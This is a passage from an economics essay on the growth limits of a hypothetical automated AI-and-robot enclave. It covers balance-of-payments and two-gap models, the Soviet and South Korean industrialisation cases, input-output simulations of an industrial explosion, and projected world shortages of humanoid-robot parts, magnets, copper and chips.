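
Acemoglu and Ventura considered this escape but ruled it out by assuming that each new product needs a worker to run its production. Wages rise as the country gets richer, which makes adding products more expensive, so the number of products stays constant. That argument is weak for an automated enclave. If AI can design a product and set up its production at a steady cost, the number of products can grow along with revenue. Customers' budgets would then be the limit, because once the enclave received most of what people and firms in the legacy economy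 spend on goods, its new products would mainly replace its older ones.

Selling in more countries also helps, but only for a while. If the price elasticity of demand (η) is 2, reaching four times as many customers lets the enclave sell the same quantity at twice the price. But if its exports double every year, the price returns to its original level in about two years, and the enclave eventually runs out of new countries to sell to.

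The enclave could also make its imports cheaper by selling machines to its suppliers. Suppose machinery is 30 percent of the cost of making a bearing, and the bearing maker buys it from the enclave. With an η of 2, machine prices fall at 0.33 a year and the cost of bearings at about 0.10. If the bearing maker passes the savings on, the enclave's purchases can grow at 0.46 a year instead of 0.36. A supplier with competitors would probably have to pass the savings on, but the only maker of a special chemical could keep them as profit or pay them out in wages, much as Prebisch described. For purchases to grow at 0.69 again, the enclave's machines would have to account for the entire cost of the bearing, which would make the bearing factory effectively part of the enclave, though separately owned.

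## How the enclave would pay for its inputs

If an enclave's exports don't earn enough to pay for its imports, it needs investors or lenders to cover the difference, or it has to buy less. Poor countries that import machinery face the same choice. Economists have modeled their problem either by treating export growth as a ceiling on economic growth or by asking whether saving or foreign currency runs short first.

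### Export growth as a ceiling

A country's imports cannot outgrow its exports for long unless lenders keep financing a widening deficit. Thirlwall (1979), in *The balance of payments constraint as an explanation of international growth rate*, turned this into a formula. Suppose export and import prices move together. To keep trade balanced, imports must then grow at the same rate as exports, x. When the country's income grows by 1 percent, its imports grow by π percent, where π is the income elasticity of demand for imports. If income grows at rate g, imports grow at πg, so trade stays balanced only if πg = x, or

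g = x / π

A country with export growth of 6 percent a year and a π of 1.5 can therefore grow by 4 percent a year. If it tries to grow faster, it runs short of foreign currency and the government has to limit spending. Factories then stand partly idle, and firms put off investment.

The formula fits the postwar growth of rich countries well. For 1951–1973, it predicts growth of 2.7 percent a year for Britain and 5.2 percent for Italy, and the actual rates were 2.7 and 5.1 percent. The main exception is Japan. Under the formula, it could have grown by 12.5 percent a year, but it grew by 9.5 percent and built up a large trade surplus, presumably because its industry could not expand any faster. Across the 11 countries with data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual growth was 0.89.

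The enclave in the $10 billion example imports a tenth of each addition to its equipment. Its imports grow as fast as its investment, so π is 1, and it can keep doubling every year only if its export earnings also double. If the price elasticity of demand is 2, falling export prices hold the growth of those earnings to 0.36 a year. The enclave could then keep doubling every year, a growth rate of 0.69, only if π were 0.52. This would require cutting the imported share of its new equipment by 28 percent every year, from 10 percent to about 2 percent after five years.

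Outside funding changes the result less than one might expect. Thirlwall (2011), in *Balance of payments constrained growth models*, gives a version in which exports pay for a share θ of imports and foreign capital pays for the rest. If the inflow of capital grows in step with the economy, the formula becomes

g = θx / (π − (1 − θ))

If exports grow by 10 percent, π is 2 and there is no foreign capital, growth is 5 percent. If foreign capital pays for a tenth of imports, growth is slightly lower, at 4.7 percent, because the inflow grows more slowly than exports. When π is 1, as in the enclave example, the formula reduces to g = x whatever share of imports investors pay for. Investors can let the enclave start out larger, but to keep it growing faster than its exports they would have to pay for a rising share of its imports.

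### Saving or foreign currency

Hollis Chenery and Alan Strout's 1966 article *Foreign Assistance and Economic Development* adds a second possible limit. A growing country must save enough to pay for its investment, and it must also earn enough foreign currency to buy the machines it cannot make. Foreign aid can make up a shortfall in either, and the country needs enough to fill the larger of the two gaps.

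Bacha (1982), in *Growth with Limited Supplies of Foreign Exchange*, writes this two-gap model as a pair of growth rates. Leaving out imported materials, and assuming that the country can export less than its maximum if it wants to, they are:

- saving limit: g = a(s + f)
- foreign-currency limit: g = a(e + f) / m

Here a is yearly output per dollar of equipment, s the share of output saved, e the largest share of output that foreigners will buy, f outside funding as a share of output, and m the imported share of new equipment. The country grows at the lower of the two rates.

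In the enclave example, a is 1 and m is 0.1. If the enclave reinvests everything, s is also 1. With $1 billion of exports and no funding, both limits are 100 percent. If the legacy economy will buy only $500 million of the enclave's goods, the foreign-currency limit falls to 50 percent. The enclave then adds $5 billion of equipment instead of $10 billion, and half its capacity stands idle for lack of imported parts.

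If investors contribute $500 million, growth returns to 100 percent. Each dollar lets the enclave add $10 of equipment, because it buys the tenth of each machine that the enclave cannot make, and idle capacity makes the rest. Above about $560 million, the enclave reaches its saving limit, and each further dollar adds only $1 of equipment. Chenery used the same reasoning to argue that aid is most productive in countries that are short of foreign currency.

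The next table shows an enclave that can earn up to $1 billion from exports in year 1, a limit that rises 30 percent each year. The enclave reinvests everything and never becomes able to make the missing tenth.

| Year | Equipment without investors | Growth that year | Equipment with $1 billion a year from investors | Growth that year | Funding needed that year to double every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
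| 1 | $10 billion | 100% | $10 billion | 110% | none |
| 2 | $20 billion | 65% | $21 billion | 105% | $0.7 billion |
| 3 | $33 billion | 51% | $43 billion | 63% | $2.3 billion |
| 5 | $72 billion | 40% | $102 billion | 38% | $13 billion |
| 7 | $138 billion | 35% | $188 billion | 31% | $59 billion |
| 10 | $330 billion | 32% | $410 billion | 28% | $501 billion |

Without investors, the enclave's growth falls toward 30 percent a year, as Thirlwall's formula predicts. A steady $1 billion a year from investors delays the slowdown by about a year. To double every year, the enclave would need about $980 billion from investors over the decade. It would then own equipment worth $10.2 trillion at starting prices, so investors who expected that outcome might provide the money.

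### Objections to both models

An early objection to Thirlwall's formula was that it is true by definition. If trade is balanced and π is import growth divided by income growth, then x/π has to equal income growth. McCombie raised this problem in 1981 but later defended the formula, arguing in *Criticisms and defences of the balance-of-payments constrained growth model* (McCombie, 2011) that economists estimate π from equations that also include prices. If prices were mainly responsible for balancing trade, they would have large effects in those equations, but the effects are usually small.

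Krugman's 45-degree rule is essentially the same relationship as Thirlwall's, but he reversed the causation. In his view, fast productivity growth brings new products, which raise demand for the country's exports. He called the idea that trade elasticities determine growth "fundamentally implausible" because he saw no way for them to affect productivity.

McCombie offers three replies. First, if variety were what mattered, the United States, with its huge and sophisticated economy, should face an unusually high income elasticity of demand for its exports, and it doesn't. Second, a country that specializes further in coffee won't make world demand for coffee grow faster. Third, slow growth can hold back productivity, since manufacturers that expand slowly install less new equipment and learn less. In industry, an extra percentage point of output growth typically comes with about half a point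 of extra productivity growth.

Krugman's account probably fits an automated enclave better. The enclave's capacity grows because its machines build more machines, and while it is small, it can partly choose how fast its exports grow (x). Thirlwall's ceiling on growth becomes more relevant once the enclave is a large seller.

Another critic, Thomas Palley, argued that π adjusts, because a country with idle capacity imports less. McCombie considers this implausible over the long run for countries, whose dependence on imports is hard to reduce. It seems quite plausible for an enclave. In the example with $500 million of exports, half of the machines sit idle, and the owner would surely try to make gears with them, even if the gears cost several times the market price to make.

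The two-gap model has a similar weakness. Chenery and Strout expected a typical country to be short of skills at first, then of saving and finally of foreign currency. Fei and Ranis (1967), in *Foreign Assistance and Economic Development Revisited*, objected that this sequence assumes that saving and import behavior stay fixed while the country's whole structure of production changes. They also criticized the model for assuming that donors always fill the larger gap. It does not explain how a country adjusts when donors give less, which is more likely.

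Easterly (1999), in *The Ghost of Financing Gap*, tested a version of the model that more than 90 percent of the World Bank's country economists still used. It predicts that each dollar of aid raises investment by at least a dollar, and that growth rises in proportion to the previous year's investment. Among 88 countries that received aid between 1965 and 1995, investment rose at least one for one with aid in only six. In 36, more aid went with significantly less investment. The predicted link between investment and growth held in only four of 138 countries. Only Tunisia passed both tests, which could easily be chance.

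Zambia shows how large the errors could be. If aid had raised investment and growth as the model predicts, Zambia would have become an industrialized country, but it remained one of the poorest in the world.

Easterly points out that the first test doesn't show that aid reduces investment, because a drought can lower investment and bring in more aid at the same time. Both tests are about short-run effects, and other studies find a long-run link between investment and growth. *Foreign Aid, Conditionality and Ghost of the Financing Gap*, a reply in the same debate, defends the lenders' practice more than the model's predictions. It argues that lenders use such models flexibly, as a starting point for talks with donors and governments.

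Most of Easterly's evidence concerns the saving gap, but he also reports finding no support for the trade gap. For an enclave, the link from funding to investment should be stronger than it was for aid, since investors can insist that their money go into parts and machines. The link from investment to growth is less certain. The table uses an assumed yield of one dollar of output per year for each dollar of equipment. Nobody has run an enclave, so that yield could be much too high, as it was for Zambia.

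### The Soviet Union

The first Soviet five-year plan (1928–1932) depended on Western machine tools, turbines and equipment for whole tractor factories. The government paid with grain, timber, oil and furs. Grain exports rose from almost nothing in 1929 to about 5 million tons a year in 1930 and 1931. Over the same period, the world price of wheat fell by more than half, while machinery prices fell much less.

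Grain brought in only about a fifth of export earnings, but the prices of other raw materials were falling too. In official Soviet trade statistics, export earnings fell from about 920 million rubles in 1929 to 810 million in 1931, even though the country was shipping much more. Imports rose over the same period from about 880 million to 1.1 billion rubles, roughly $570 million at the official exchange rate. Machinery made up more than half of the 1931 total. Credit, much of it short-term and from Germany, covered most of the difference between imports and exports. By the end of 1931, the Soviet Union owed about 1.4 billion rubles, or 1.7 years of exports.

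The Soviet state could not go on borrowing at that rate. Imports fell to about 700 million rubles in 1932 and 350 million in 1933, less than a third of their peak. In terms of the two-gap model, the state could easily raise saving by forcing peasants to hand over grain, but it was short of foreign currency. It kept exporting grain during the famine of 1932–33, which killed more than five million people.

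Industry still grew quickly, by about 19 percent a year according to official figures and perhaps half that according to Western estimates. Thirlwall's formula would have predicted a contraction, since export earnings were falling. Growth continued partly because the country had used its imports to build factories that made machines. Its output of metal-cutting machine tools rose from about 2,000 in 1928 to about 20,000 in 1932. An enclave in the same position would benefit from spending its early import budget on equipment to make the goods it imports.

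### South Korea

In 1963, as its boom began, South Korea exported $87 million worth of goods, enough to cover 16 percent of its $560 million import bill. American aid covered much of the gap. By 1973, exports had reached $3.2 billion, about three quarters of the $4.2 billion import bill. Machinery and transport equipment made up more than a quarter of those imports.

Most of the new exports were manufactured goods. According to Chenery's *Changes in Trade Shares and Economic Growth*, total exports rose from 4.9 to 31.8 percent of national output over the decade, and manufactured exports from 1.2 to 24.3 percent. Output grew by about 10 percent a year, which implies that exports grew by about a third each year, close to the 30 percent in the table above. Export prices roughly kept up with import prices until oil prices quadrupled at the end of 1973.

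South Korea also borrowed heavily. Its foreign debt grew from about $90 million in 1962 to more than $4 billion in 1973, or about 1.3 years of exports. That was not much less than the Soviet burden in 1931. But South Korea's exports were growing by more than 40 percent a year in dollars, while Soviet export earnings were shrinking, so lenders could expect South Korea to repay.

A fixed π fits South Korea poorly. McCombie reports a study of eight Asian and Latin American economies in which Thirlwall's original formula failed only for South Korea. A version that adds up separate industries did fit, because the country kept moving into goods with fast-growing world demand. Krugman could cite the same history as a case of growth creating new exports, so it doesn't settle the argument about causation.

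South Korea's experience is also a poor guide to how much an enclave could sell. After a decade of very rapid growth, the country still supplied only about half a percent of world exports, so it could expand without pushing prices down much. If its exports had doubled every year from 1963, they would have reached $89 billion in 1973, or about 15 percent of the world total.

### An enclave inside one country

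Both countries had to earn or borrow foreign currency. An enclave in the United States would earn dollars and pay its American suppliers in dollars. Thirlwall notes that regions sharing a currency do not face the balance-of-payments problem in the same form, because they have no exchange rate to defend. Each firm in the enclave would instead be limited by its own cash. A robot maker whose sales and funding don't cover its bills has to buy less or go bankrupt, even if the country has plenty of foreign currency.

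An enclave in the United States could pay for foreign parts more easily than one in a small country, because foreign suppliers readily accept dollars. In a small country, an import bill that doubled every year could soon exhaust the central bank's reserves, and Thirlwall's original limit would apply to the host country.

The enclave's owners can also invest more capital than most poor countries could borrow. Bacha shows that enough outside capital can remove the foreign-currency limit. Suppose lenders let debt rise to a fixed share k of the value of equipment. Each new dollar of equipment then brings in k dollars of loans and requires m dollars of imports. If k is larger than m, faster growth brings in more foreign currency than it uses. Bacha suggests this may explain why colonies with ample capital from the mother country never ran short of foreign currency.

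When k is smaller than m, the limit becomes

g = (ae − kr) / (m − k)

where r is the interest rate. If the enclave can sell only 5 percent of its output, it grows by 50 percent a year without debt. With debt equal to 5 percent of its equipment and interest of 8 percent, it can grow by 92 percent. Once k exceeds 10 percent, the limit disappears. That does not seem like much to ask of lenders, who often advance more than half the price of ordinary machinery. But they do so because they could resell the machinery if the borrower failed, and equipment that is useful only inside the enclave might fetch very little.

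Money from investors also doesn't increase the supply of chips or bearings. A well-funded enclave could still face physical shortages, and it would face them sooner because it could afford to grow faster.

Investors eventually want a return, and a return in goods can slow the enclave's growth less than cash would. Suppose the enclave can sell only $500 million of goods and has no outside funding. A cash dividend of $100 million comes out of its import budget, so it adds $1 billion less equipment. If it instead gives its owners $100 million worth of cars or houses that it can make without imported parts, it loses no growth, because half of its capacity was idle. This works only for goods the owners want to use themselves, because any they resold would compete with the enclave's exports.

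The enclave would have difficulty paying cash dividends for a long time. In the table's last column, investors put in about $980 billion over ten years. A 5 percent dividend on that sum would cost $49 billion in year 11, when exports would bring in only $14 billion. Until the enclave sold much more or imported much less, early investors could get their money back only by selling their shares to new investors.

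## Simulations built on national input-output tables

The examples so far have assumed that a dollar of equipment produces a dollar of output a year. This assumption can be checked against government statistics. An input-output table records, in dollars, what each industry bought from every other industry in a year, such as the steel that carmakers bought. Dividing an entry by the buyer's total output gives the amount of that input bought per dollar of output, for instance 5 cents of steel per dollar of cars. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and machines and how fast they wear out. The US government surveys businesses for these tables every five years, and the latest full set covers 2017.

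### The growth rate of a fully automated economy

Suppose an economy makes a single product, a general-purpose machine. Each dollar of yearly output requires 80 cents of equipment, uses up 45 cents of materials, and wears out 5 cents of equipment. That leaves 50 cents to invest, so the stock of equipment can grow at 0.50/0.80, or 0.625 a year, and double in 1.1 years. With hundreds of industries, we also have to find the proportions in which they can all grow together. The highest rate at which they can all grow is the von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann.

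Binder calculates this rate for 398 US industries in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), assuming that robots and AI replace every worker and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Present operating hours, free labor | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Present hours, with the cost of robots and computers | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
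| The same, with robots and computing ten times as costly | 0.33 | 2.1 years |
| Round-the-clock operation, normal robot and computing costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| The same, with costlier mining and energy and with construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The results are similar for other rich countries. With free labor, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data Binder considers unreliable.

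In a later article, Binder writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. But according to the table above, it would lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1. The slowdown matters for an enclave, which may well have to buy its chips and some of its robot parts from outside.

In an economy growing this fast, machinery would make up 17 percent of output, compared with 1 percent today, and primary metals nearly 7 percent, compared with 0.6 percent. Robots would account for only 1.4 percent and data centers for 0.5 percent.

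Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, had already reached a similar doubling time by two simpler methods. In 2022, US manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought. If all of that value went into new equipment, the stock would double in about two years, or in 1.4 years if the new equipment also began producing immediately. Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to more than offset the cost of robots, and better management by AI to shorten the doubling time further, to about a year or less.

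Their second method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six laborers earning $40,000 each would pay for itself in five months. But robot makers would soon need new factories, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI engineering then lowers it to about one year.

The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the first method. Their appendix also ends with an estimate of "a few years". The first method counts only the manufacturers' own capital, but the mines and power plants that supply them would have to double as well, or the manufacturers would face the same problem as an enclave that outgrows its suppliers.

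### A small sector with outside investment

Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a simple model of an automated sector that starts from nothing. The sector reinvests all its output, and the existing economy also sends it a steady flow of goods. In the model,

dK/dt = gK + sY

K is the sector's stock of equipment, g its von Neumann growth rate, Y the yearly output of the existing economy, and s the share of that output invested in the new sector. If K is zero at the start and Y stays constant, the solution is

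K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Let v be the equipment needed per dollar of yearly output. Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy, so that K/v equals Y. This happens at

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/s)

About 13 percent of US output goes into buildings, equipment and housing. Binder treats this as a rough upper limit on s, since the rest of the economy makes consumer goods and services that the new sector could not use. Binder finds that total output doubles in about five years when s is 13 percent, and in about twelve years when s is 0.1 percent, or roughly $30 billion a year. With g at 0.6 and v at 3, the formula gives 4.5 and 12.5 years, respectively.

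Investment matters so little because the sector doubles every 1.2 years. If investors put in half as much, the sector is always half as large, which puts it one doubling time behind. Cutting investment from 13 percent to 0.1 percent halves it about seven times, which delays the sector by about eight years.

This result depends on the assumption that the sector comes to make almost everything it needs, on schedule and at no extra cost. The supply of bought-in inputs stays at sY a year while the sector's total additions grow as sY × e^(gt), so the bought-in share of each addition is e^(−gt). That share falls from 100 percent at the start to 50 percent after 1.2 years, 9 percent after four years and 0.25 percent after ten.

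Suppose instead that a tenth of each addition must always come from outside, and that the outside supply cannot grow. After 3.8 years, the sector needs all the outside goods it receives to supply that tenth, and from then on it can add only a fixed amount of equipment each year.

| Share of GDP invested | Years to double total output in Binder's formula | Years if a tenth must always come from outside |
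|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 32 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 | about 300 |

With heavy investment, total output almost doubles before the missing tenth matters much, but with light investment the sector stalls while it is still small. It could sell some of its products to buy more parts, but only if its suppliers could make more. Binder's formula is thus insensitive to investment mostly because it assumes that the sector becomes self-sufficient.

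### Converting the existing economy

Binder's more detailed simulation divides the US economy into 71 sectors, with no separate enclave, and looks for the fastest way to convert it to heavy industry. An imaginary planner decides how much each sector produces and where to install new equipment. No sector can produce more than its equipment allows, and household consumption stays at today's level.

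The planner's final goal makes little difference. According to the turnpike theorem, an economy with enough time should first move toward its fastest-growing mix of industries and turn to the desired product only near the end. Similarly, a driver on a long trip takes the highway even when it is not the most direct route.

| Electricity and other utilities | Present operating hours | Round-the-clock operation |
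|---|---|---|
| Twice today's output | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Machinery and metals double within months because they are a small part of the US economy, and the planner can divert many resources to them. Utilities are already large, and power plants need a lot of equipment per dollar of output. Binder uses utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size because everything requires energy. The number of robots passes 20 million in about year 4 and reaches hundreds of millions by year 8 with round-the-clock operation.

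With realistic construction delays, utilities take about four years to double for the first time, up from 2.4. If people also consume half of national output, and new capital takes half a year to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Even with 70 percent consumed and a one-year delay, utilities double within seven years. Dismantling existing buildings and machines for their parts saves a few months at most, because the majority are still in use or, like houses, of little value to a factory.

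For an enclave, the fast growth in machinery is the most doubtful of these results. The planner can assign every lathe in the country to making more lathes, but an enclave would have to buy that capacity from firms with other customers, probably at rising prices.

### Older methods supplied with modern robots

One extension of these calculations more closely models trade between economies at different stages of development. It uses US tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 and treats each year's economy as an island with its own production methods. Only the 2017 island can build robots and computers, which it ships to the others to replace their workers. The islands can also exchange up to 97 goods, such as electricity and aluminum, that have changed little enough to compare across decades. Each island must supply everything else itself, so a 1972 aluminum smelter relies on 1972 builders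 and law firms.

Older factories used more workers and less machinery for each ton of output, which was a drawback when wages were rising but becomes an advantage once robots are cheap. When the islands trade only goods comparable in physical units such as tons, the maximum growth rate rises from 0.88 to 1.12 a year, and the doubling time falls from 9.5 months to 7.4. Both growth rates assume round-the-clock operation, very fast construction, and no spending on offices and other things that only human workers need. Much of the heavy industry ends up using the oldest methods.

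An enclave might therefore grow faster by combining imported robots and computers with simple, labor-intensive factories. But all the islands in this exercise grow at the same rate, so the 2017 island always builds as many robots as the others need, whereas real suppliers in the legacy economy might grow by a few percent a year. The exercise measures the benefit of specialization when supply keeps up with demand, but does not show how long supply would keep up.

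### Trade, scarce products and queues

Part 2 holds net exports fixed, so any extra chips or bearings must come from new domestic plants. But the tables count a purchased part the same way whether it came from Ohio or Japan, so the simulation lets the United States expand its output of parts it now mostly imports, using the average methods of each part's industry.

Those industries are broad. In the 71-sector version, machinery is a single sector that includes gears, gas turbines, farm tractors and chipmaking equipment. The simulation treats them as one product, so spare tractor capacity can relieve a shortage of chipmaking equipment. Another sector, computers and electronics, combines advanced processors with thermostats. The 398-industry tables are more detailed, but they still cannot show whether the right grade of bearing is available.

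In comments under the name djbinder, Binder doubted that semiconductors would be a bottleneck in an economy already built for fast growth. Binder argued that they would be a small part of its equipment, and that it could make up for long production times by building more chip plants. Binder also doubted that there would be a chip bottleneck during the transition, but had not studied this in detail and conceded that one might be hidden inside a larger sector.

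An input's small share of costs is poor evidence that a shortage of it would be harmless. Part 1 of the series tests what happens if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc need 20 times as much equipment per ton. Growth falls only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year, because mining these metals is a small part of the economy. The test shows convincingly that more expensive copper would do little to slow growth, but it doesn't cover an enclave that can buy only half the copper it needs this year, at any price.

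The simulations also allow for the time it takes to build a factory or a machine, but not for the wait before work begins. In a later version with separate delays for each industry, a large power transformer takes three months to make, although in practice customers wait years for delivery. Leaving out the wait makes sense for steady growth, where suppliers have expanded along with their customers. At the start of a boom, suppliers have not yet expanded, so the enclave has to wait its turn or pay to skip the queue.

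Binder claims that the autonomous sector needs no "inputs from the nonautomated economy". This holds if AI can do every job in every industry the sector depends on, and the sector already contains all those industries in the right proportions. The first automated factories would meet neither condition. Binder's small-sector model begins with goods from the existing economy, so the claim describes the sector's eventual state.

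### What happens if some tasks stay manual

Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of labor, because workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one. An enclave that doubled every year would take a little over four years to grow that much. Binder expects that by then AI could probably do the remaining tasks too.

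*GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth from the research group Epoch AI, instead puts incomplete automation at the center. AI takes over tasks gradually, and the tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is a poor substitute for too little of another. The model combines the amounts of work done on all tasks, Tᵢ, into a total:

T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

The lower ρ is, the more the scarcest tasks limit the total. If ρ is −0.5, giving a third of tasks unlimited labor raises the total only 2.25-fold.

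Epoch's default for ρ is −0.65. If AI could do unlimited amounts of 95 percent of tasks, the total would then rise about 100-fold if workers stayed in their old jobs, and about 2,000-fold if they moved freely to the remaining tasks. If tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, as in an input-output table, the total would not rise if workers stayed put, and would rise 20-fold, Binder's figure, if they moved freely. Binder's recipes are therefore stricter than Epoch's, and Binder's result is optimistic because it assumes that nearly every task can be automated and that workers can move to the rest.

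Moving workers is not enough to supply bought-in parts. A former accountant cannot make bearings without a bearing plant, which takes time to build. Epoch's value for ρ is also of limited use here because it comes from estimates for whole economies, which are weak evidence on whether a robot can run without one of its gears.

Epoch's model also makes rapid expansion expensive. By default, adding equipment at a rate of 10 percent of the existing stock a year costs 5 percent extra, and adding it at 100 percent a year costs 50 percent extra. The penalty rises more steeply for computer hardware, because its supply chain is hard to expand. These penalties are a crude way to represent overstretched suppliers, but Binder's main simulations have none. However, Epoch's model does not distinguish physical from mental work and has no market prices, so it cannot show how a chip shortage would affect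 an enclave's import bill.

Some historical evidence supports treating tasks as complements. The economists Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023, even though the machines they already used kept improving. By their estimate, most of the growth came from using machines for more kinds of work. An enclave that kept getting better at making robot frames but still had to buy its chips and gears would give up that source of growth.

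## Counting the years until world supply of a part or metal runs short

A count of physical units can show when gears alone would run short, which input-output tables can't do because they put gears, tractors and chipmaking equipment into a single machinery sector. The count requires the world's yearly output of a part, the number of those parts in each machine, and the number of machines the enclave builds.

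The formula is the one for the turning point in the Lewis model, with a different measure of supply:

T = ln(C/D) / (g − h)

C is the yearly supply available to the enclave, D is what the enclave uses now, and g and h are the same growth rates as before. Most of the counts below set C equal to the whole world's output, not just the surplus available at close to the old price. T is then the latest possible date of a shortage, when the enclave would need every unit the world makes.

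If supply is constant, T is the number of times D must double to reach C, multiplied by the doubling time. Ten is about 2 to the power of 3.3, so a tenfold error in C changes T by about 3.3 doubling times for any part or metal. That is about 3.3 years for an enclave that doubles every year, so a rough estimate of C is often enough, as it was for the surplus.

Growth in supply makes the same error shift the date further. If demand doubles every year, a tenfold error moves the date by 3.3 years when supply is constant, but by 6.6 years when supply doubles every two years. The shift is ln(10)/(g − h), where g and h are the growth rates of demand and supply. Even 3.3 years is a large error if demand is only five doublings away from exceeding supply.

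### The parts of a humanoid robot

The most detailed count so far comes from Epoch AI. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) compiled a bill of materials for a humanoid robot, listing each part and how many the robot needs. They then divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number in one robot.

The scarcest parts are reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in the study needs six, mainly for joints that bear weight, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. The limit is the same for cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, because the world makes 2 million a year and each robot needs four.

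Manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, by the same study's estimate. If the humanoid industry stands in for the enclave, D is the amount of the part or metal used in those robots. After five doublings, output reaches 512,000 humanoids a year, which is above the reducer ceiling.

| Part | Humanoids a year if robots got all of it | Years at a six-month doubling time | Years at a one-year doubling time | Years at one year if supply doubles every two years |
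|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 3.0 | 6.0 | 12 |
| Torque sensors, precise encoders | 1.25 million | 3.1 | 6.3 | 13 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13 |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 4.1 | 8.1 | 16 |

In the last column, supply doubles every two years while demand doubles every year, so demand takes twice as long to catch up with supply as it would if supply stayed fixed. The study's baseline for reducers assumes the same supply growth, with output reaching twice its present level by 2028 and four times by 2030.

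This section counts years from 2025. Metalnomist's *UBTech Humanoid Robot Growth Signals New Rare Earth Magnet Demand* (2026) gives a figure of about 18,000 humanoids for that year. Using it would bring the dates forward by at most four months. The doubling time is much less certain than the starting figure. Humanoid output has recently doubled every six months, but Denain and Rivière consider this anomalous, since the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. If the trend continued to 2031, manufacturers would be building about 75 million humanoids a year, 150 times the present reducer ceiling.

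In 2026, Figure, an American robot maker, went from building one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. But Tesla was still installing its first production lines for its Optimus robot in July, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

Most other parts are far from running short. Making a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1 percent of the world's cameras, and the world makes tens of billions of bearings. The study's figures for the scarcer parts are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little about their output.

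McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* ranks the parts somewhat differently from Epoch's count. It rates strain wave reducers as being at high risk of shortage, but cycloidal ones as easier to scale because many industries already use them. It lists roller screws, which have few makers and few substitutes, as the greatest concern. The two rankings are compatible, since Epoch's count measures present output and McKinsey's analysis is mostly about how hard that output would be to expand.

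McKinsey also points out that the world makes plenty of linear guides, the rails that moving parts slide along, but few of them are compact and durable enough for a humanoid. For such a part, C is much smaller than world output.

### Robot output in 2030

Denain and Rivière also estimate how many robots the world could be building by the end of 2030. They suppose that robots suddenly become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, so that demand is nearly unlimited.

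| Robot | Output in 2025 | Clearly achievable yearly rate, end of 2030 | Plausible or ambitious | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The forecast is for about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 and 1.5–3 million a year three years later. That means doubling every nine to twelve months, so even this cautious forecast has production growing about as fast as the enclave in the earlier examples. It assumes that ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion, and it leaves out robots that help build more robots.

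The higher forecasts depend on reducer output growing 10- to 30-fold. If that took four years, output would double every 14 months at the low end and every 10 months at the high end. An enclave that doubles every year would outgrow the slower supply after about 29 years and would never outgrow the faster one. If reducer output doubled every two years instead, the same enclave would run short after ten years. The date is therefore very sensitive to h, though no industry is likely to keep doubling every 10 or 14 months for decades. An error in the growth rate of supply can matter far more than a tenfold error in its present size.

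### Magnets, metals and chips

The same method works for materials, though the figures are rougher. Most robot motors contain neodymium-iron-boron magnets, which are made with rare-earth metals. Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* puts the need at 2 to 4 kg per humanoid. According to Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets*, 10 billion humanoids would need magnets equal to 186 times the world's yearly output. At 4 kg per humanoid, that implies the world makes about 215,000 tons of these magnets a year.

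Mining figures support this estimate. The US Geological Survey puts world mine output in 2025 at 390,000 tons of rare-earth oxide. Roughly a fifth of that is the two metals that matter most for magnets. A magnet is about 30 percent rare earth by weight, so the ore would be enough for about 220,000 tons of magnets.

The world produced 29 million tons of refined copper in 2025 (Flanagan 2026, *Copper*). A market analyst told S&P Global (2026) that 10 billion humanoids could take four times the world's yearly copper output, which works out at about 10 kg each.

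Electrical steel, which forms the cores of motors, is harder to count. SteelHome (2020) puts world output of the motor grade at 13.4 million tons in 2019. That is certainly too low now, since China alone had capacity for 14.6 million tons in 2024, according to Mysteel's *CSM* (2025). But even if output has doubled since 2019, that would add only one doubling to the count. The motor of an electric car contains about 30 kg, according to CWIEME Berlin, a trade fair for motor and transformer makers. The table assumes 10 kg for a humanoid, which is probably an overestimate.

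The chip figures are rough estimates. The world makes about 40 billion gigabytes of working memory a year, and a high-end robot computer has 128 gigabytes. Chip plants can process about 10 million silicon wafers a year at the 7-nanometer generation or better, and each wafer might yield 100 robot processors.

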